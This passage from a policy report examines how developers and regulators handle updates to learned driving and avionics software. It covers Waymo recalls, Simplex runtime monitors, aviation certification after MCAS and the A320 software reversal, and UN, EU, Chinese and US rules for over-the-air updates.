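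A developer can often avoid the choice by restricting where the fleet operates, so that waiting for a permanent remedy leads to lost service instead of injuries. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction covered all 3,791 affected cars while Waymo developed a permanent remedy.

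Restrictions work only if the developer keeps them until the fix is good enough. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA on freeway construction zones shows how hard this is to judge. After six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Cars entered construction zones again in May, which led to a second restriction and the June recall. Waymo started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it began sending out the new software.

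The problem came back, and Waymo issued the November recall days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). Hale, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026), counted 11 entries into closed lanes and reported that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways because it had no final fix. The June software may have made such entries rarer, but the public record does not give a rate before and after. A restriction also stops the fleet from collecting driverless miles in the conditions the fix is for, so the evidence for lifting the restriction has to come from simulation and from cars with safety drivers.

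### A fixed controller behind the learned one

Keeping cars off flooded roads is a limit that retraining does not change. The Simplex arrangement builds such a limit into each unit. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001, and according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purposes included testing new controllers safely and updating them while a system was running. It has three parts:

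- a high-performance controller, such as a learned driving model, which nobody has proved safe;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do no more than brake to a halt;
- a run-time monitor, which decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. For a car approaching a stationary object at speed v, with a delay t before braking starts and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

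d = vt + v² / (2a)

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is 4.5 + 18.75, or about 23 metres. If the monitor hands over control before the clear distance falls below this distance, the car stops in time regardless of the learned model's output.

For more complicated systems, engineers have to calculate the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. Nesti and colleagues calculated this set for a balancing pendulum but used fixed limits on speed and distance for a small wheeled robot. A cautious estimate of the set makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this problem by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. Its tests included a physical robot driven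 by a learned model.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The learned model proposes actions, and the monitor determines whether they reach the brakes and steering. Since the monitor and the safe controller stay the same when the model changes, the evidence for them remains valid after the update.

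This can greatly reduce what the developer has to prove about each version. Let h be the rate at which the learned model creates a dangerous situation, and q the chance that the fixed parts fail to prevent the accident. The accident rate is then

h × q

Suppose the target is one accident per 100 million miles. Without the fixed parts, the invented fleet would need about 300 million accident-free miles, or 499 days of driving, to show with 95% confidence that a new version meets the target. If the developer has already established that q is at most 1 in 1,000, it needs to show only that h is at most one per 100,000 miles. That takes about 300,000 miles without a dangerous situation, which the fleet drives in half a day.

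The saving depends on q staying the same after retraining. A new version may create different kinds of dangerous situation, including some that the safe controller handles badly. The saving also applies only to accidents that the fixed parts were designed to prevent. Emergency braking, for example, does not prevent another vehicle from hitting the car from behind.

### When the monitor and the model share perception

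Simplex fails when both parts rely on the same mistaken view of the road. If the monitor takes its list of obstacles from the learned model and the model has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear. Zheng and colleagues point out that reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong model of the world.

Even a small overlap can greatly increase the accident rate. Suppose 1% of dangerous situations come from a perception error that also blinds the monitor, and the fixed parts fail in all of these but in only 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The overall q is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, and the accident rate is 11 times what the developer calculated with q = 0.001. Separate sensors and a different detection method reduce the overlap. *GURU* (2026) notes that designers of nuclear control systems use diverse designs as their established defence against software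 faults shared by identical copies.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states this point as a theorem. It models the software as a network in which faults spread from one function to the next. If the safety layer uses output from a function that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, a fault in that function can reach both and cause an accident, so the guarantee no longer holds. The safety layer may use functions that are independent of the detector, provided they work correctly.

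Bansal and colleagues tested such a system in a driving simulator. Its safety layer detects obstacles from lidar with a geometric method instead of a learned one. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This minimum height increases with distance, which limits the speed at which the car can always stop in time.

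The researchers simulated a missed obstacle by recording a learned driver on an empty road, then replaying its actions with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each arrangement ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane, where it was harmless.

| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
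| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that also uses learned lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, but the basic version also stopped for the harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The other version used lane positions to ease off the accelerator instead of braking in most runs. In a separate test with another simulator, the safety layer reported the obstacle to a planner, which could then choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

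Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26%, so the case for the system rests mainly on the proof. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests took place in daylight and clear weather without other traffic. The proof would cover a stopped lorry that the learned model fails to detect, if the car is below the speed limit that the geometry sets, but not a pedestrian stepping into the road.

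The version with lane detection also loses some of the advantage for a fleet that retrains its model, because its lane information comes from the learned driver and each update can change what the safety layer receives. One network produces both lane and obstacle detection, so a bad round of training could damage them together, although Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither uses the other's output. The developer would need new evidence about lane detection for every version of the model, while the basic safety layer needs none.

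The basic layer's false stops would be a serious problem in a large fleet. If it made one needless emergency stop per 10,000 miles, the invented fleet would make 60 a day, each risking a rear-end collision. Any mistake in the layer would also be present in all 4,000 cars, and any fix would have to be verified before release.

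## How aviation authorities treat software that changes

An aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft, and every aircraft of that type must match the approved design, including its software. A manufacturer must therefore change the approved design before it changes the software. The rules for such changes predate machine learning, but the US and European authorities are basing their treatment of AI on them.

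### Approving a design and its changes

The authority records its approval in a type certificate. US regulations class later changes as minor or major. A change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has already accepted, but for a major change it must first show the FAA that the altered design meets the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same two classes.

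Aviation authorities class a software change as major or minor by its effect rather than by the amount of code changed. Rewriting a thousand lines that format maintenance messages may be minor, while altering one number that limits how far the software can move a control surface is likely to be major.

Under the changed product rule, a changed aircraft has to meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, by default. The manufacturer can use older rules if the change is not significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where the newer rules would be impractical or add little safety. A change counts as significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Boeing obtained certification for the 737 MAX under this system in 2017, through an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

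The amount of evidence an authority expects depends on how severe a failure could be. The FAA uses five design assurance levels, one for each class of hazard. The table also gives the usual limits for airliners and the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Most frequent acceptable rate, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
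|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | About 1 in a billion | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | About 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major | C | About 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor | D | May be more frequent | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | No limit | 0 |

A fleet cannot practically fly enough hours to show that a system meets the strictest limit. By the formula for failure-free miles, 95% confidence would require about 3 billion hours without a failure. If 6,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take about 167 years. Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked the software, and changing the software can invalidate some of that evidence.

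### Re-verifying changed software

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, a standard from 2011, as a way to show that software meets their rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it as the classic example of a shared standard. Under the standard, engineers write requirements for the software, derive more detailed requirements from them, write code to meet those, and test the code against the requirements. They also record trace links, which connect each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

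When engineers change the software, they use these links to find what else the change could affect. Suppose they correct the formula that converts air pressure to altitude. They identify every function that uses the altitude, check whether the correction alters timing or memory use, update the requirements, and repeat the affected tests. They also run regression tests on older functions. Functions that the change cannot affect keep their existing evidence. The engineers then record the result as a new version, with its own number and list of known problems.

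Much of this analysis fails when engineers retrain a neural network. The FAA points out that engineers cannot trace a network's thousands of weights (its learned parameters) to the requirements for the system. If retraining shifts all the weights slightly, any output may change, so engineers cannot keep earlier evidence about any part of the model's behaviour by arguing that the change did not affect that part.

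Test coverage, a standard check, also loses its value for neural networks. Engineers measure how much of the code their tests exercise because untested code may contain an undiscovered fault. But Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single input exercises every neuron in a network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

The FAA separates the model, a mathematical function, from the code and hardware that run it, which engineers can develop by conventional methods. If retraining changes only the weights, the evidence that this code multiplies and adds correctly still applies. The developer can also reuse the requirements and the test set, but has to measure the new model's behaviour again across the whole operational design domain.

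### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous it is to change a function without updating its safety assessment. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software with no machine learning. When the aircraft's nose rose too steeply relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. That version activated only when both the angle and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

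After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees per activation and removed the g-force condition. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now set off the system repeatedly.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which the FAA and nine other aviation authorities took part, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew about the expanded function, but key certification engineers did not.

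The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major". If 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the usual limit for a major failure allows about 12 failures a year across the fleet, while the limit for a catastrophic failure allows about one every 830 years. Boeing tested its rating in a simulator, but the tests did not include a faulty angle-of-attack reading and the confusing alarms it would cause.

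Faulty angle readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX that March. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two angle sensors and to activate only once per event.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that authorities assess each change in the context of the whole aircraft and revise the changed product rule accordingly. The lesson for change control is that engineers have to revisit the hazard rating whenever a change gives software more authority, and make sure everyone who relied on the old rating knows.

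### The A320 software reversal

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people. Airbus's analysis pointed to an elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus said on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. As with MCAS, the software involved no machine learning.

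EASA issued an emergency order the same day, warning that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength. Airlines had to replace or modify every computer of the affected standard, L104, before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. The replacement was an earlier standard, L103+. Most aircraft could receive it as a software change, but some older ones needed different hardware.

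Airbus estimated that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. It said that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December, so airlines had made the change on about 98% of the 6,000 in three days.

To reverse the change so quickly, airlines and authorities had to know which standard each aircraft carried, and L103+ had to be an already approved design with its own safety evidence. A developer that kept only its latest model, or could not tell which units ran it, would have had to produce and assure a new version while the fleet waited. But L104 had also been approved, so approval did not guarantee that the newer standard was safer than the old one in every respect.

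### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's roadmap of July 2024 applies the existing regulatory system to learned models. The agency's rules for aircraft equipment require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptable consequences. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned systems, but it regards the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware as inadequate because that guidance depends on trace links.

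One possible replacement is a set of three Overarching Properties, which the FAA has studied with NASA and industry:

- intent, which means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs;
- correctness, which means that the system does what the specification requires under foreseeable conditions;
- innocuity, which means that anything the system does beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect on safety.

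The FAA considers innocuity the hardest property to show for AI. A trained model may have learned behaviour that nobody specified and no test has triggered. A backdoor from poisoned training data would be an extreme example.

Recordings from service supply training data for new versions, each of which needs its own assurance. They can also reveal faults in the current version and show how urgently those faults need correcting. This monitoring is part of the continued operational safety programme that already covers conventional aircraft systems. The manufacturer has to consider the full range of operating conditions at the start, and the programme would deal with any later change that takes the aircraft outside that range.

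The time needed for assurance delays every correction that depends on a new version. Suppose the invented fleet of driverless cars followed the same rule, and assurance took 90 days. The cars would drive 54 million miles on the old version between the end of training and the release. If the new version corrected a flaw that caused one failure per million miles, the flaw would cause about 54 more failures before the release. Several teams working in parallel could release versions more often, but each correction would still wait 90 days. The FAA wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for assuring a revision, but the roadmap does not specify how much evidence a small round of retraining would need.

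The agency says learning systems, which change in operation, may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 it expected work on learning systems to remain in early research for more than three years, and gave it lower priority than work on learned systems. It thought US and foreign authorities might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years.

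In the meantime, the FAA is gaining experience from individual low-risk projects. One is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which advises pilots on the best altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that would take more computing power. Collins rated the function at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with existing rules. Bezzecchi's co-author Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.

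Such projects were meant to lead to wider policy. The roadmap scheduled draft policy documents for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026. It set no date for advisory circulars, in which the FAA describes generally acceptable ways to comply.

### EASA's limits on criticality

EASA began with general guidance instead. Its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, who takes every action. Level 2 systems can take actions under a person's full oversight. Level 3 systems act under remote human supervision or with nobody involved, as a driverless car would.

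In the concept paper, EASA limits how critical a learned component may be. For supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, it will at first accept no components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which has no labels, it will accept only level D. The agency says this is because there is little operational experience and some of the hardest objectives for critical systems still lack an agreed means of compliance. One such objective is to limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data.

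EASA also does not allow a lower assurance level for a component inside the machine-learning part of a system. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent component would cover its failure. Therefore, a manufacturer with a learned controller and a verified backup, as in the Simplex arrangement, could not use the backup to justify less rigorous development of the learned part, though the backup may still make the aircraft safer. The FAA is similarly cautious and asks, as a research question, why a system that can guarantee safe performance should be the backup rather than the main controller.

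The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects through special conditions. It calls for "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and to show that the model performs well enough on new data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe what this involves for a model that changes:

- The manufacturer trains the model away from the aircraft and installs a fixed version of it.
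- It documents the whole process, from data collection to the installed model, so that engineers can trace how each version came about.
- It tests performance on data independent of the training set.
- If the hardware or software that runs the model changes, it analyses which assurance objectives it has to meet again.

EASA's two stated purposes for recording data in operation are to monitor the system's safety continuously and to support investigations of accidents and incidents. A manufacturer that wants to use these recordings for retraining, which is not one of these purposes, has to show that they suit the new version. Recordings useful for investigating rare incidents may represent ordinary flights poorly.

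### The proposed European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, the first step towards binding requirements. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first notice as open to comment from crewed and uncrewed aviation.

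EASA's proposal excludes learning in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* places the exclusion in the provision on scope, DS.AI.010, which also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and covers only Levels 1 and 2.

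Retraining remains possible, but EASA told Halldale that it expects learning to happen offline and new models to be introduced through controlled, documented changes. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records. Their training, validation and test data would have to represent the system's operating conditions, with controls on data quality and on independence between the data sets. Organisations that update a fleet frequently would need to keep their test data out of later training sets, or the tests would gradually lose their independence.

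The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that manufacturers must not pool pilot-derived data for commercial purposes. It wants any use of the data to require pilots' collective consent and to stay within the scope of the system that was originally certified. These restrictions would rule out much of what a robotaxi operator can do with its fleet's logs.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems. A developer can train a reinforcement learning model in a simulator and install a fixed version, so the extension does not necessarily mean that a model may learn in flight.

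In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask, including how a developer will detect gradual changes in the data and worsening performance after deployment. EASA also proposes a test for whether the AI tools that approved organisations use need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if people fully and independently verify the output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. By this reasoning, an automatic labeller would need qualification if a manufacturer trained a safety-related model on labels that nobody had checked.

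### The joint standard for machine learning

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, are developing a common standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Manufacturers hope that American and European aviation authorities will both accept it, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software.

SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) date their joint committee to 2019. It published a statement of concerns in April 2021 and a taxonomy in December 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft of the standard from 1 August to mid-September 2025. At the time, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A later EUROCAE work programme lists a supporting document for ED-324 and a study of reinforcement learning as drafts due in June 2027.

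According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The draft describes a W-shaped process made of two linked Vs. In the first, engineers define, train and verify the model. In the second, they build it into the aircraft's software or hardware and verify it again, because it may behave slightly differently on an aircraft's small computer than on the powerful machines used to train it.

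The authorities have different reservations about the draft. EASA is worried about whether it will arrive in time to support the new European rules. The FAA objects to its emphasis on the development process and wants more evaluation of the model that actually goes into service. It has described six characteristics on which manufacturers should set requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | What the manufacturer has to establish |
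|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large the errors are likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs |

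This disagreement matters for a fleet that retrains its model. If approval rests mainly on the development process, a manufacturer can reuse much of the evidence for a new version trained in the same way, whereas approval based on the finished model requires measuring all six characteristics again for every version. Measuring each version is better at catching a round of training that went wrong despite following the approved process, as happened in the retraining experiments on driving planners. It need not be slow if the manufacturer can automate the measurements, but the tests still have to cover the conditions in which a new version could fail.

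Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate US and European requirements could force manufacturers to certify the same system twice, and the cost might keep machine learning out of aircraft. They recommend that the authorities review early projects together and accept each other's findings where possible. A manufacturer that updates its system often would face the extra cost with every new version.

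## How road-vehicle authorities treat software that changes

Road-vehicle authorities differ on whether to approve a design before it enters service, as aviation authorities do. In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a new type of car, and some later updates need approval too. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA acts when a defect comes to light.

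### Approval before sale and self-certification

Under type approval, the system used in Europe and Japan, a manufacturer submits its design and sample vehicles to a government authority. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, checks them against the rules and issues a certificate covering every car built to that design. Countries in a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals under the UN regulations they apply, so a manufacturer does not have to repeat the same tests in each country.

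In 2022, the EU extended type approval to driverless cars with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Germany's approval authority, the KBA, issues these approvals for small production series. According to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, the manufacturer must first hold a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to control risk.

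In the United States, the manufacturer itself declares that a car meets the federal safety standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. None of them covers how well a car must drive itself. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars and barred Waymo's from freeways in November 2026.

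In Europe, a type-approved car has to keep matching its approval, so the manufacturer must check every update against it. A US manufacturer has no approval to amend and can normally release an update without telling NHTSA. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars receives a retrained model every 42 days, or about nine times a year, and one of the nine updates fixes a safety defect. NHTSA would receive a recall report about that update, while a European authority could inspect records of all nine.

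### Regulation 156 on software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires those records. The EU made the regulation compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. It covers both the manufacturer's procedures and the updates.

The manufacturer first sets up a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying software versions, finding which other systems an update could affect, choosing the right vehicles to receive it, and protecting it from tampering. The approval authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. Without this certificate, the manufacturer cannot get its vehicles approved under the regulation.

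The manufacturer gives an identification number, the RXSWIN, to the software relevant to each approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to a car's steering approval under Regulation 79. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look it up in the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions that number covers. The register also holds data for checking that nobody has altered the software.

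Before each release, the manufacturer has to answer several questions:

- Does the update change a system that has type approval?
- Would it make any of the information or test results behind that approval wrong?
- Does it add, remove or alter a function that the authority assessed?
- Could it affect another system that the car needs for safe driving?

A manufacturer can normally change the colour scheme of the map display without involving the authority, but may need to involve it when changing how the car steers in an emergency. If an update affects an approval, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval before releasing it, and the RXSWIN must change.

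For every update, the manufacturer records its purpose, the systems it affects, the tests it passed and the cars meant to receive it. The manufacturer also records how those cars were configured before and after the update. These records let the authority check the decisions that the manufacturer made alone.

Over-the-air updates must meet further rules. The car must have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the user what the update changes and prevent driving during any installation that would make driving unsafe.

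The RXSWIN works less well for fleets that retrain often. It must change when an update leads to an extension or a new approval, but it can stay the same after other updates. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different models, and an investigator would need to get the exact version from the register or the car. Deciding whether an update needs an extension or a new approval also relies on predicting the update's effects. As in aviation, engineers who retrain a neural network cannot easily show that any part of its behaviour has stayed the same.

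A companion rule, UN Regulation 155, requires an audited system for finding, assessing and responding to cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including attacks on the servers that send updates. Such a system helps against an intruder who breaks into a car or alters data in transit, but not against a bystander who tampers with a road sign.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 156 governs how a manufacturer changes software but sets no standard for driving. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules adopted two texts that set such a standard. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is a parallel text under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China.

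Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force the same day, which should be about 30 January 2027. Japan's transport ministry also expected it to take effect around then. The ministry counts 65 members of the agreement, so 14 would have to object to stop the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, "roughly one month" after the vote, which is inconsistent with the formal notice.

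The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its assurance case and its monitoring of cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. In the January draft of the global regulation, as described by Sidley, the safety management system covers development, production, deployment and the period afterwards, with regular internal and independent audits.

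The assurance case must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. The authority can question the evidence, ask for demonstrations and require more tests.

The minimum standard is the safety of a competent and careful human driver, which the rules do not express as a crash rate. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard. One might compare its system with a model of a reference driver, and another might assess the system's behaviour in specified situations. The guidance does not favour any approach, so two authorities could accept quite different evidence for the same claim.

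Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems, report certain events to the authorities, and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Each car must store safety-related data so that investigators can reconstruct an event.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented research that used a database of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to study which measurements could give early warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with 0.832. Both measures are useful for ranking events, but most alarms would still be false because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

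### Retrained models under the UN rules

A UN paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows regulated safety systems to use AI that has already been trained (what the FAA calls "learned" systems) but not AI that keeps learning in the field ("learning" systems). Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again before sending it out under Regulation 156. The new version also needs a fresh assessment.

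It is less clear how large a change has to be before the authority must look at the car again. The working group listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for its second phase, along with driving systems that consist of a single AI model. It has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals.

The answer will determine how often a fleet can update. Suppose an authority took 60 days to assess each new version and handled one at a time. A developer that finished a version every 42 days could release only seven of every ten. If the authority instead examined only versions that crossed some threshold, the developer could release most versions immediately, but a harmful change might fall below the threshold. The earlier retraining experiments on driving planners show why this is a danger.

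The Netherlands proposed another solution in October 2026. Authorities would audit a manufacturer's AI management system, including its handling of data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. This would avoid product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. It would suit fleets whose models are retrained often, but, as in aviation, a manufacturer can follow every approved procedure and still produce a worse model.

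Authorities have also lacked the expertise that such an audit would require. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the 2025 proposal for a UN group on AI, explained that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing the development of safety-critical AI. The group's first consolidated draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists poisoned data, unrepresentative data and gradual changes in operating conditions among the risks, with examples of good practice for each. Auditors can use the draft to ask better questions, but because it is a reference document, it creates no duty to defend against poisoning.

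Japan has warned that when a driving system uses one model for everything from perception to decisions, investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or trace its cause. That would weaken the monitoring rules, which depend on manufacturers learning from each event, and make the effects of an update harder to predict.

Other proposals deal with failures of many cars at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, and wants the rules to state explicitly that in-service findings lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. The United Kingdom has suggested considering requirements for how cars behave when remote support fails to arrive, as happened in the San Francisco stoppage. These proposals are candidates for later amendments, so Regulation 185 will probably take effect without them.

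### China's rules on updates

China requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the government before releasing them. A 2022 notice from a centre under its industry ministry sorts updates into three groups. If an update does not affect safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the manufacturer can release it after filing. If an update affects any of these, the manufacturer must also submit evidence that the car still meets the rules, and must amend the car's approval if its registered specifications change. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the ministry's approval.

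These levels come from the usual scale for road vehicles. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain. Under this rule, a robotaxi's retrained driving model would need approval even if the developer considered the change small. This avoids having to set a threshold for how large a change must be to need approval, but it could slow down frequent retraining.

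In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator barred manufacturers from sending software updates without filing them first, and required them to treat any update that removes a defect as a recall. The recall rule prevents a company from passing off the repair of a dangerous flaw as a routine improvement. A mandatory standard for software updates, similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

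China also issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When such a system cannot continue, it must try to stop the vehicle in a safe place or at the roadside, and may stop it in its lane only if a severe failure makes that necessary. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detail (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

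### How a US recall works over the air

The global regulation does not automatically change US law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected to consider adding it to their national rules, and a country that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing to the UN forum. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text, though the rules may still influence US regulators and manufacturers.

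NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long comment period on possible topics on 31 July 2026. The topics include assurance cases, remote assistance, road works and changes to cars after deployment. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. For now, recalls are the main federal control over dangerous updates.

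A recall is a legal process and does not always require taking the car to a garage. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. The report describes the defect, how the manufacturer discovered it, the number of vehicles affected and the planned remedy. The manufacturer must also notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. If the manufacturer does not act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall.

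Manufacturers still have these duties when they send the remedy over the air. In September 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped its driver-assistance software recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to the company the next month to ask why, and pointed out that an update that fixes a safety defect requires a recall. Updates that only improve comfort or add features do not require one.

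A robotaxi company can complete the process very quickly because it usually owns the cars, so it does not have to wait for thousands of people to respond to a letter or accept an installation. It can also keep a car off the road until the update has finished.

The manufacturer then sends NHTSA regular reports on how many vehicles have received the remedy. A completion rate of 100% means that every car has received the software, but does not show that the remedy works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, and sent the remedy over the air. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy in April 2024, after updated cars were involved in further crashes.

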